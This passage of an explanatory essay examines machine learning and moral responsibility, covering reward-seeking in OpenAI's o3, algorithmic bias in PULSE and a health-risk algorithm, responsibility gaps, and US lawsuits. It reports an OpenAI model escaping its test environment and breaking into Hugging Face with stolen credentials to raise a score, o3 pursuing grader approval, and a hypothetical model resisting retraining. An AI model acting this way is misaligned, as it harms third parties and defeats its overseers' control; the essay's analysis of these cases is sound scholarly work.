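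The experiment does not show whether the model values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect something else. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both, and they treat it as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The model also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its released products, although the team warns that such training might only teach a reward-seeking model what graders reward in more situations.

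Not every model shows the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's course project on a much less capable model, so it does not undermine the o3 result, but it suggests that training by reward need not produce reward-seeking and that the amount or kind of training matters.

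### Why a trait might spread

Training by reward can make a trait more common even if the grader doesn't look for it or detect it, as long as the trait occurs more often in answers that score well. Suppose half of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and 60 per cent of those answers earn a reward, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. If each answer became more common in proportion to its reward, the share with this reasoning would rise from 50 to 60 per cent in one round, because 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6.

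Biologists use the Price equation to relate the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. In a policy small enough to calculate exactly, traits correlated with reward became more common and traits negatively correlated with it became rarer, although the reward function was the same every time. The equation closely matched these changes.

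In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a related method, Trait Selection Decomposition, for separating the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and check it on several models and training methods. Their framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, because those strategies can earn rewards on more tasks. For example, if 10,000 training tasks are divided equally among 100 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can earn rewards on 100 tasks, while finding out what the grader rewards can earn them on all 10,000.

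*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion in a toy model, where reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training was varied enough. This is awkward for developers, who usually vary training to remove shortcuts like running to the right. Variety removes shortcuts that fail in some environments, but it doesn't remove a strategy of pleasing the grader, because that works in all of them.

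These frameworks explain how reward-seeking could spread and are consistent with the o3 results, but they also allow for other motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least as plausible as a desire for high reward on the current task, and that they carry different risks. For example, a model that wanted to avoid being retrained would also try to score well during training. To distinguish it from a reward-seeker, researchers would have to test it in situations where getting a high score and avoiding retraining require different actions.

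## Tracing biased output to the data or to design choices

A model without any aim can still serve one group of people worse than another. Calling it curve fitting then suggests an excuse for its designers, that the algorithm only reproduced the pattern in its data. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* reasons this way about a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it marked down applicants from women's colleges. The tool had learned from a workforce that was 60 per cent male, and the paper blames the data, not the computations. In interviews for *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence*, some developers and entrepreneurs said that they had not intended any bias and so had no duty to correct it. One developer said, "we're using the data we can get."

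The claim about training does not by itself support this excuse. Besides the data, someone has to choose a function family, a loss, an optimiser and the output to predict. Experiments can often show whether those choices contributed to a particular harm.

### The PULSE dispute

A well-known argument about blaming biased output on the data began in June 2020 with PULSE, a program that turns a coarse, pixelated picture of a face into a sharp one. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) point out that many different sharp faces shrink to the same coarse picture, so no program can reliably recover the original. PULSE instead searches for a realistic face that matches the coarse picture when shrunk. The Duke University team generated these faces with StyleGAN, a portrait generator that Nvidia researchers had trained on photographs from Flickr, rather than training its own network.

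On 20 June, a Twitter user gave PULSE a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a picture of a white man. According to VentureBeat, it also turned Muhammad Ali white and gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said the network had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that exactly the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," as quoted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias*.

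*Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (Kurenkov, 2020) collects the debate that followed. On 22 June, LeCun pointed out that he had not written that systems are biased *only* when data is biased. He listed five causes of what he called societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the loss and how people deploy the system. He still held that the bias in PULSE came from the data, and he considered data the main cause in modern systems because networks now learn features that people used to design by hand. The computer scientist Charles Isbell answered that this framing "moves responsibility away from the designer of an algorithm", who then has less reason to look for hidden assumptions.

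They also disagreed about who should act. LeCun had written on 21 June that engineers had a greater duty to be careful than researchers, because bias does far more damage in a product than in a research paper. Critics replied that engineers get their methods from researchers. One of them, Michael Rovatsos, noted that nobody left the damage to the ozone layer for refrigerator manufacturers to solve. Others defended LeCun, arguing that researchers need the existing data sets to compare their results with earlier work, and that reporting the bias is enough. LeCun later told The Verge that he had never denied that research helps to set norms for engineers.

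Menon and colleagues looked for the cause. They widened and narrowed the region that PULSE searches and restarted the search from many random points, but neither change seemed to have an effect. The search found a matching face for 79 per cent of pictures of Black people and 83 per cent of pictures of white people, too small a difference to explain the results. The remaining possible cause was StyleGAN. An earlier analysis had classified 72.6 per cent of StyleGAN's generated faces as white and 10.1 per cent as Black.

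These checks support LeCun's account of PULSE, but StyleGAN's output depends on its design as well as its training data. Generators of its type can leave out kinds of picture that are present in their training data, a failure called mode collapse, and the Duke team thought this might have made the bias in the training photographs worse. Showing whether it did would require comparing the 72.6 per cent figure with the share of white faces in those photographs.

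### Holding the data fixed

A direct way to test whether a design choice contributed to a harm is to keep the data the same, change the design, and see whether the harm changes. Suppose eight people have the value 0 and two have the value 10, and a model must give one prediction for all ten.

| Loss to minimise | Best prediction | Error for each of the eight | Error for each of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
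| Sum of absolute errors | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum of squared errors | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Largest single error | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For a prediction c between 0 and 10, the absolute errors add up to 8c + 2(10 − c) = 20 + 6c, which is smallest at c = 0. The squared errors add up to 8c² + 2(10 − c)², which is smallest at the average, c = 2. The data are the same in every row, so differences in how badly the model serves the minority come only from the choice of loss.

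El Mahdi El Mhamdi also argued during the PULSE dispute that the choice of loss matters, but he expected the opposite effect. He wrote that squared error would make almost everyone look white and that absolute error might let more people look Black. In the ten-person example, absolute error is the loss under which the minority has no effect on the result. He was right that the choice matters, but its effect has to be worked out for each problem.

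LeCun's preferred remedy was to make each category equally frequent in training. Here, that means including each of the two minority records four times, which gives eight records of each kind and moves the squared-error prediction to 5. Multiplying those two records' squared errors by four is the same calculation, even though it looks like a change to the loss rather than a correction to the data.

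The groups are in conflict because the model has to make the same prediction for everyone. If it had an input that distinguished the two people from the eight, it could predict 10 for the two and 0 for the eight, and every loss in the table would be zero. A pixelated face often lacks the information needed to make such a distinction.

### Cats, dogs and faces

In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021), Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues ran this kind of test on PULSE with images of cats and dogs. With a generator trained on 80 per cent dogs and 20 per cent cats, PULSE turned 80 per cent of the cats into dogs and only 2 per cent of the dogs into cats. With the proportions reversed, it turned 98 per cent of the dogs into cats and 1 per cent of the cats into dogs. As in LeCun's Senegal prediction, changing the majority in the training data reversed the bias.

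The team then tried *posterior sampling*, which picks a picture at random, in proportion to how probable each one is given the coarse picture. With the same mix of 80 per cent dogs, it made about as many mistakes on dogs as on cats. In this experiment, the data determined which animal PULSE got wrong more often, but PULSE's way of choosing a picture caused much of the imbalance.

A short calculation shows how a sensible goal can produce such a result. Suppose that any given cat is twice as likely as any given dog to produce one of the most cat-like coarse pictures. Because dogs are four times as common, the probability that such a picture shows a dog is

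0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

A method that always outputs the most probable animal will therefore never output a cat for these pictures. Posterior sampling outputs a cat a third of the time, but it is right only 5/9 of the time, compared with 2/3 for always choosing a dog.

Jalal and colleagues also proved that two goals conflict when one group is a majority and can't always be distinguished from the others in the coarse pictures. No method can then both give every group the same error rate and keep each group's share of the output equal to its share of the input. With 80 dogs and 20 cats, for example, keeping the shares unchanged means turning as many dogs into cats as cats into dogs. If 10 of each are turned, the error rate is 12.5 per cent for dogs and 50 per cent for cats. The data don't determine which goal to give up, so the designer has to choose.

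*Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) later compared five methods on human faces, training them on a racially balanced collection and on one with the skew typical of large face data sets. Skewed data made most of the methods less fair. A method called DDRM was the fairest of the five with balanced data and the least fair with skewed data, whereas the fairness of posterior sampling changed little. Even with balanced data, none of the methods was fair by the paper's statistical tests. The effect of the data depends so much on the method that it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the unfairness comes from each.

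### Predicting cost instead of need

In a more serious case, hospitals in the United States used an algorithm's health-risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that qualified patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Closing the gap would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

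A health care algorithm that predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year did not use race as an input, and it fitted its data well. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost the system about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The accurate cost predictions were therefore biased as predictions of need, and testing them against held-out cost data would not have revealed the problem.

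Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked as highest risk.

| Output to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
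| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of what to predict nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer confirmed the original bias using its own records of 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, their measure of bias fell by 84 per cent.

The researchers themselves call this a change to the data, since every training example includes the desired output. But the patients, the inputs and the training procedure stayed the same, and someone at the manufacturer had chosen which quantity would stand for need. The data could not have determined that choice, because the records contained both costs and diagnoses. The choice was not unusual, since a review of the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

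### Compression, optimisers and chance

A design choice that seems unrelated to any group of people can still affect some groups more than others. Engineers often compress a trained network so that it needs less memory and computation, either by removing parameters (*pruning*) or by storing them with less precision (*quantisation*). Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) found that compression barely changed overall accuracy but caused many errors on a small subset of examples, and that pruning did the most damage where the relevant features were rare in the data. A large drop in accuracy for a small group may barely change the average. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the test examples and its accuracy falls from 90 to 70 per cent, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points.

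Sara Hooker built a general argument on such results in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021). She also cites the length of training. A pattern that occurs in few examples contributes little to the average loss, so a network may learn it late, or not at all if training stops early. Another of her examples is *differential privacy*, a family of techniques that limit how much any one person's record can influence the model. This protects privacy, but it can also make the model learn less from people who resemble few others in the data.

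Hooker accepts that data matter, but she has a practical objection to relying on better data. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises it as two conditions that engineers rarely meet: knowing in advance which attributes will be linked to harm, and having complete and reliable labels for those attributes. In the ten-person example, nobody could have copied the two minority records without knowing which they were. A designer who can't identify the affected group can still choose a method that is less likely to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases.

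*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) adds the choice of optimiser to the list. It reports that this choice affected both accuracy and the gaps between groups more consistently than model size or batch size did. This is consistent with the earlier two-weight example, in which different optimisers reached different functions that fitted the data equally well.

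*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained six copies of a speech model with the same data and design, varying only the random seed. The copies differed in how unequally they treated demographic groups. For Black speakers, they varied 2.7 times as widely as the margin of error from a single copy would suggest. This variation came from the seed, not from the data or anyone's decision. But the team that trains a model does decide how many copies to train, whether to compare them by group, and which one to release.

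The fixed-data test therefore needs several seeds for each design. With only one model per design, a difference in the gap between groups may be due to chance. In the same speech study, Black speakers were the worst-served group at every compression setting the researchers tried. Changing that setting was not enough to remove the disadvantage, so anyone trying to remove it would have had to look elsewhere, including in the data.

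### Whether weighing errors is a value judgement

Philosophers have a more general argument that designers cannot hold the data solely responsible, based on *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough, and that this should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, explains how the philosopher Koray Karaca applies this to machine learning. The person who builds the model decides whether training counts all errors equally or gives some more weight, and how much more.

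Suppose a model gives the probability p that a patient has cancer, and that missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Further tests are worthwhile when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 4.8 per cent. No number of scans can show whether the right ratio is 20 or 5, so choosing it is a judgement. Counting all errors equally is also a judgement, which sets the ratio at 1 and the threshold at 50 per cent.

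In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Justin Biddle makes a similar case about programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A stricter threshold misses fewer people who would reoffend but labels more people dangerous who would not. Gabbrielle Johnson goes further in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, arguing that values enter a learning program's internal design as well as its data and the decisions people base on it, because the data do not determine which function to choose.

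An obvious objection is that a general method is not designed for any particular use. Legendre published least squares in a book about comets, and he could not have weighed the harm of a missed cancer. Replying to Rudner in 1956, Richard Jeffrey similarly argued that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses, because the same hypothesis may matter in many situations where mistakes have different consequences. A model for the ten people could likewise report an 80 per cent chance of 0 and a 20 per cent chance of 10, and leave its users to decide what to do.

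This reply works well for the inventor of a method, but less well for someone who trains a model to select patients. That person already knows how the model will be used, and a probability of the wrong outcome doesn't help. The health-risk scores were well calibrated for cost, but a hospital could not have turned them into good estimates of need by changing the threshold. Rudner had also anticipated the reply. Settling on a probability means accepting that the evidence for that number is good enough, so the judgement still has to be made, just at an earlier step.

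Inventors also know some things about their methods that hold for any use, which may include a tendency to drop rare cases, and they choose the default settings that many users will never change. In *Five views on the foundations of data science* (Kristal, McCradden and colleagues, 2026), Melissa McCradden writes that "there are no neutral choices" here, and that deciding not to look for bias reflects values too. Her point is persuasive about tests that a designer could easily have run, but the inventor of a general method can't be expected to test every possible application.

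### Who controls which choice

LeCun's distinction between researchers and engineers is too coarse for assigning responsibility, because a researcher may write an algorithm, publish a trained network, or both. Separating people by the choices they control is more useful. Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues (2021), in *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning*, point out that people choose the task, the data, the training procedure and the measures of success, and then deploy and monitor the system. Those people often work for different organisations.

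| Role | Choices | Health-risk algorithm | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a general method | Default loss and settings, which tests to report, warnings about known weaknesses | Inventors of standard prediction methods | The Duke team, which designed the search |
| Collector of the data | Whom to include, what to record, how to document it | Insurers and hospitals | Nvidia researchers, who compiled the photographs |
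| Team that trains a model | Which data to use, the output to predict, the weight of each error, which copy to release | The manufacturer, which chose cost | Nvidia researchers, who trained StyleGAN |
| Deployer | Whether to use the model, for whom, at what threshold and with what checks | The hospital system, which used the scores to select patients | Anyone who puts the program to practical use |

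A developer who is "using the data we can get" may have no control over the second row, but can usually still change the weight of each error, measure results separately for each group, publish them, or decide that the model is not good enough to release.

People who make the later choices in the table can seldom fully repair an earlier one. In the health case, doctors reviewed many of the patients before enrolment, and 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent. If the doctors had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the share would have been 26.9 per cent. The doctors corrected a small part of the bias, while the manufacturer could remove most of it by changing the output.

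PULSE shows how responsibility can pass between roles when researchers publish trained networks. The Duke team chose StyleGAN, whose training photographs others had selected, and LeCun himself noted that anyone who builds on a trained model takes on its biases. The team had also tested PULSE on a collection of celebrity portraits that was almost 90 per cent white, and the search always found a match. After the Obama picture spread, the researchers added a section on bias and a *model card*, a short document on a model's intended uses and known limits. The card describes the face version as purely an art project and warns against using it to identify people. A police force that ignored the warning would be making its own choice, but people who used the program in its first days had no such warning.

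## Assigning responsibility for behaviour nobody foresaw

In July 2026, an OpenAI model that was taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reports that OpenAI had switched off the model's safety filters to measure its raw ability. To raise its score, the model escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, taking about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Nobody had chosen to attack Hugging Face, so it is less obvious what anyone did wrong than in the health-cost case, where someone had chosen the quantity that caused the harm.

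### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this kind of situation in 2004 and called it a *responsibility gap*. In a passage quoted by Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, he wrote that the usual ways of assigning responsibility fail when "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to answer for them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could foresee what it would do.
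- A learning system acquires some of its behaviour from data or experience, without anyone having written it.
- Neither the makers nor the users can control or predict that behaviour.
- Blaming the machine itself makes no sense.
- Therefore, when such behaviour causes harm, there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Matthias thought that society would have to ban such machines or accept the gap, as Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*.

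How learning works bears on only two of these steps, the claim that nobody wrote the behaviour and the claim that nobody can predict it. Learning systems do acquire behaviour that nobody wrote, but the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because people can often foresee a kind of result without foreseeing any particular one.

Hilbert illustrates this with dice. Suppose a game does damage whenever five rolls in a row come out the same. Nobody can predict the next roll, but the probability of five matching rolls is 6 × (1/6)⁵, or 1 in 1,296. (Hilbert gives about 0.01 per cent, which is the probability of rolling one particular number five times.) If 1,000 people each roll five times, the chance of at least one match is 54 per cent, and with 10,000 people it is over 99.9 per cent. A company that sells the game to 10,000 people can't reasonably call the damage a surprise.

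OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people. The company can therefore predict that some conversations will go badly, even though it cannot predict which ones.

Matthias's argument is stronger when even the kind of harm is new. Before the experiments on emergent misalignment in 2025, a company that trained a model to write insecure code had little reason to expect the model to say that AI should dominate people, so there could have been a real gap in responsibility. Any such gap narrowed once researchers published the result, because later developers could test for the behaviour.

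### Taking a risk and pressing start

One reply to Matthias is that makers control whether to release a system, even if they don't control everything it does afterwards. If they know it may do serious harm and release it without precautions, we can blame them for that decision. This argument fits the Hugging Face attack fairly well. OpenAI had removed the filters and asked the model for a high score on a hacking test, so an attack on a real target was a danger worth guarding against, whatever route the model took.

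The reply is weaker when nobody knew of the danger. Everyone who releases new software knows that something unexpected might happen, but that is too vague for them to work out what to test or change. It seems fair to blame makers for dangers that reasonable tests would have revealed, but that doesn't settle who is responsible for harm those tests would have missed.

Calderonio looks instead at the moment when someone starts the system. He imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a start button. One day a part is missing. Rather than stop, the robots make a substitute from other parts and produce a car that differs from the design. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, since they only carried out a program that a person had started. Unlike someone woken by an alarm clock, who can stay in bed, the factory can't refuse to start. Even if a programmer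 programmed it to refuse at random, the refusal would come from the programmer's will.

Calderonio applies this to a case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which a commander activates an autonomous weapon and it kills the wrong person. Calderonio thinks blame is still possible, because the commander chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make mistakes.

This example relies mostly on the commander's knowledge. A passenger who presses a button in a lift also sets a machine going, but nobody would blame the passenger if the cable snapped. The person who starts an AI system is often a customer who knows much less about it than the company that trained it. Calderonio accepts that it may be too much to hold the person who presses the button wholly responsible for the altered car, and says his argument narrows the gap without entirely closing it.

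A system may also cause harm long after someone started it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) describes an imagined AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. If it then causes harm, there may be no person left to sue. The paper proposes borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owners are out of reach. A court could similarly seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software. Victims might get compensation this way, but there would still be no one who deserves blame.

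### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Trystan Goetze argues that makers should take responsibility even when they are not to blame. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes his idea of *moral entanglement* as a form of vicarious responsibility, which means answering for what someone or something else did. Suppose a careful owner's dog slips its lead and breaks a neighbour's window. Most people would still expect the owner to apologise and offer to pay for the glass. On this view, developers are in a similar position with the systems they make.

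This gives victims someone to turn to and developers a reason to repair the damage. But it does not change Matthias's conclusion about blame. It is also unclear which of the hundreds of people who contributed to a large model should apologise. A company can accept responsibility on behalf of all of them. This is close to *strict liability*, a legal duty to pay for harm even without being at fault.

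Other philosophers doubt that learning systems pose a special problem. Calderonio lists Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs among those who reject the gap. Tibebu and Shemtaga report that Königs questions whether such gaps matter, and that Tigard favours corrective responsibility, which concerns putting things right in future.

Societies evidently have ways of dealing with harm from other complex products when nobody is at fault. A vaccine's maker can't predict which child will have a rare reaction, and sometimes nobody did anything wrong. The United States pays for such injuries from a fund financed by a tax on every dose. Hilbert notes that about 60 per cent of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury.

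Still, the problem can be larger for a general-purpose model. A vaccine has one intended use, and trials test it on people like those who will receive it. Users ask a chatbot for things nobody has tested, and because of underspecification, two models trained the same way can pass the same tests and behave differently afterwards. The difference is one of degree, and it makes testing and monitoring more important.

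### Hilbert's five layers

Hilbert, of the University of California, Davis, writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026, thinks that machine learning itself shows where to look for the people responsible. Every learning system needs an objective, such as a loss function or a reward, and a person has to choose it before learning begins. Even in "unsupervised" learning, where nobody labels the data, someone still decides what the system should optimise. Further human decisions follow, and Hilbert arranges them in five layers.

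| Layer | Who decides | What they decide | Comparison with raising a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors and developers | What the system optimises | Parents' basic choices, such as language and values |
| 1. Training | The developer | Data, network design, feedback | Schooling, rewards and discipline |
| 2. Deployment | The provider or deployer | Audience, instructions, safeguards, warnings | The rules of a school or club |
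| 3. Use | The user | Prompts, including deliberate misuse | Directions from a teacher or friend |
| 4. Oversight | Users and operators | Whether to watch for harm and act on it | Correcting the child when something goes wrong |

At each layer, Hilbert would have courts ask the familiar questions of whether the party acted intentionally and under what description, whether its choices foreseeably caused the harm, and what share of the responsibility it should bear. The more specific its intention and the more foreseeable the harm, the greater its responsibility. Someone who makes a fair die chooses only the probabilities, but putting a six on every face would be choosing the result. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose probabilities depend on the developer's choices.

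Hilbert's examples show how responsibility can move between layers. Suppose a user sends a chatbot a prompt about a school shooting, then asks about the map of a particular school and nearby gun shops. If the chatbot's designers had cut the memory between messages and left out safeguards, so that it treated each question separately, Hilbert would hold them more responsible than the developer of the underlying model.

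He concludes that the chain of human intentions "is never broken; it is only more or less attenuated". The exception would be a system that replaced its own objective with one that did not derive from any human choice, and he says no such system exists.

### What choosing an objective makes someone answerable for

Hilbert is right that someone always chooses an objective, because fitting requires one. But the objective often explains little about a particular behaviour. Developers train almost every language model to predict the next token, whether it turns out helpful or hostile. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, whether a model became hostile depended on the training examples. Choosing the objective cannot by itself make someone responsible for an effect that appears in some models and not in others trained on the same objective.

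Nor is a chain of intentional acts enough for blame. A baker intends to bake and sell a loaf, and the customer intends to eat it. If the customer chokes, the chain from the baker's decision to the accident is unbroken, but nobody would blame the baker. Hilbert's grading therefore matters more than his chain, and applying it gives different answers in different cases:

- In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had chosen both the hacking score and the absence of filters. Some kind of attack was foreseeable, so the company bears considerable responsibility.
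- In the health-cost case, the manufacturer had specifically chosen to predict cost, and it could have checked whether cost matched need. Its responsibility is also considerable.
- Suppose a company had released a model trained on insecure code in 2024. It would have been answerable for the insecure code, but it had neither chosen nor foreseen hostility on unrelated subjects. Its responsibility for the hostility would have been close to zero. In 2026, it could have read the published experiments, so a failure to test for hostility would look negligent.

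In the 2024 case, the company's choices led to the model's hostility, yet nobody is to blame. Matthias described this gap in responsibility. Hilbert's standard allows for it, because liability depends on whether intentional decisions made a *category* of output a foreseeable risk. His layers narrow the gap by showing how often someone could have foreseen the category.

Comparing models can also show whether a developer could have prevented a harm. Hilbert cites a child-safety benchmark that scored models on emotional grooming and manipulation. Grok 4 scored 0 per cent and OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 8, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both scored 90. A company whose model scores poorly will find it hard to argue that nothing could be done when a competitor's model scores 90.

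Tibebu and Shemtaga offer a mathematical reason to doubt that responsibility can always be traced to individuals. They set four conditions for a fair system of accountability. People must have helped cause whatever they answer for, their responsibility can't exceed what they could predict, someone must bear more than a trivial share, and the shares must cover the whole outcome. They prove that in their model no system can meet all four conditions once AI agents are autonomous enough and people and agents form a feedback loop.

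Suppose, to simplify, that a doctor, a manager and an AI agent influence one another's decisions about which patients get ventilators, and that each can foresee at most 30 per cent of the result. If each is responsible only for what they could foresee, their shares add up to at most 90 per cent, and nobody is responsible for at least 10 per cent of the outcome. Assigning all of it means holding someone responsible for more than they could foresee. The theorem depends on the details of the model, but the same choice arises in ordinary law. Under strict liability, people can be held responsible for harm they could not foresee so that victims get compensation.

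Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media and AI, and he thanks a lawyer who represents thousands of plaintiffs. His argument does not depend on who makes it, but it favours plaintiffs, which is worth remembering when reading his account of what courts have decided.

### "Only a fitted function" and "grown, not built"

Arguments about blame often begin with a description of the technology. Calling a model just a fitted function makes it sound like a tool. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that AI systems are grown more than they are built, crediting the saying to his co-founder Chris Olah. Both descriptions fit the same process, in which people set up the training and an optimiser finds the parameters.

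Describing a model as a function or as something grown can support holding its makers responsible. If a model is only a function, it has no intentions, so the people who chose its data, loss and uses are responsible for what it does. If it was grown, its makers knew they were releasing something whose behaviour they had not written. As Hilbert points out, the law already has strict rules for people who keep wild animals, because nobody can fully predict what a wild animal will do.

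Either description can also serve as an excuse. Developers who call their system a fitted function can blame the data or the user, as some of the health care developers in the last section did. Those who say it was grown can describe its behaviour as a natural event that surprised them.

People have compared developers to parents and drawn opposite conclusions about who is responsible. Sparrow argued that blaming programmers for what an autonomous machine does would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Hilbert compares developers to parents who let a 15-year-old drive and are liable for the accident. Calderonio replies to Sparrow that an AI system never leaves its users' care, since it always needs their input. A company can also retrain its model, restrict it or withdraw it from sale, whereas parents have no such control over an adult child.

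Timnit Gebru, who had argued with LeCun over PULSE, and the linguist Emily Bender wrote a column for MIT Technology Review in September 2026, *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*. They argue that phrases such as "superintelligence" and "rogue models" attribute agency to products when it belongs to the companies. According to a summary by InternetUA (2026), the column also says that security experts attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to OpenAI's negligence and failure to follow basic security practices. Gebru later told Democracy Now! (2026) that technology leaders market their systems as all-powerful while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that they can avoid liability under existing laws.

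One example is the headline "Grok apologizes", which appeared after people had used X's chatbot to make sexual images, including some of children. The writer Ketan Joshi, quoted by Literary Hub, objected that such headlines removed responsibility from the people at X who had created the program. A chatbot that outputs an apology can't compensate anyone or change company policy.

Some experimental evidence suggests that wording affects how people assign responsibility. Petersen (2025) described an AI to people either as an agent or as an instrument. People with little experience of AI assigned it more responsibility when it was described as an agent, but more experienced people did not. The effect was only modestly significant (p = 0.032), and assigning more responsibility to the AI need not mean assigning less to its makers. Still, the result suggests that wording most easily influences readers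 who know least about the technology.

Gebru and Bender also play down what current models can do. The new results in mathematics and computer science have made that part of the column hard to defend, but their point about responsibility doesn't depend on it. If a model can get into another company's systems on its own, the people who run it need to take more precautions. Avoiding every word that suggests an aim would also make models harder to predict. Whether the late o3 model kept its promise, for example, depended largely on what it believed its grader rewarded. A developer who describes this as pursuing the grader's approval can foresee more of the model's behaviour, and so has fewer excuses. A clear report of the July attack can describe what the model did to raise its score and also identify who had switched off the filters.

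### Lawsuits in the United States

Courts have mostly avoided the philosophical question by asking about particular design decisions. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a young woman sued over harm from Instagram and YouTube. A law called Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that it covers publishing decisions but not design decisions, such as beauty filters, weak age checks and features that maximise engagement. In 2026 a jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent and had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", and awarded $6 million. Although the companies could not predict what each child would see, people had chosen these features.

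In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with a chatbot character on the company's app. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to treat it as speech at that stage and let most of the case go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they were at fault.

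In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that software for screening job applicants discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the case could proceed on the theory that Workday itself had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. In May 2025, she allowed the age claims to go forward on behalf of other applicants as well. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated, so Hilbert goes too far in writing that a court held a company liable as the principal of an AI agent. The agency theory is still important because it would let applicants sue the supplier of a screening model as well as the employer who used it.

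Hilbert acknowledges practical problems that tracing intentions won't solve. When several companies supply the data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it, courts need a way to divide liability among them. Krook calls this the problem of "many hands", and it can arise even when everyone could foresee the harm. Victims also have trouble proving what went wrong inside a model with billions of parameters, some harms appear only after release, and lawsuits take years. Hilbert suggests that courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, so that the company has to show it took enough care. He also proposes a specialised regulator.

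Assigning responsibility is harder in criminal law, which usually requires a guilty mind. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. A chatbot on the Replika app had told him that his plan was "very wise". A person who encouraged him in this way could have been guilty as an accessory, but a chatbot can't be. Krook proposes strict liability for users where the risks are commonly known, and for developers where there is public harm. That would close the gap by punishing people who may not have intended any crime, which is harder to justify than making them pay compensation.

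### The European Union's new product rules

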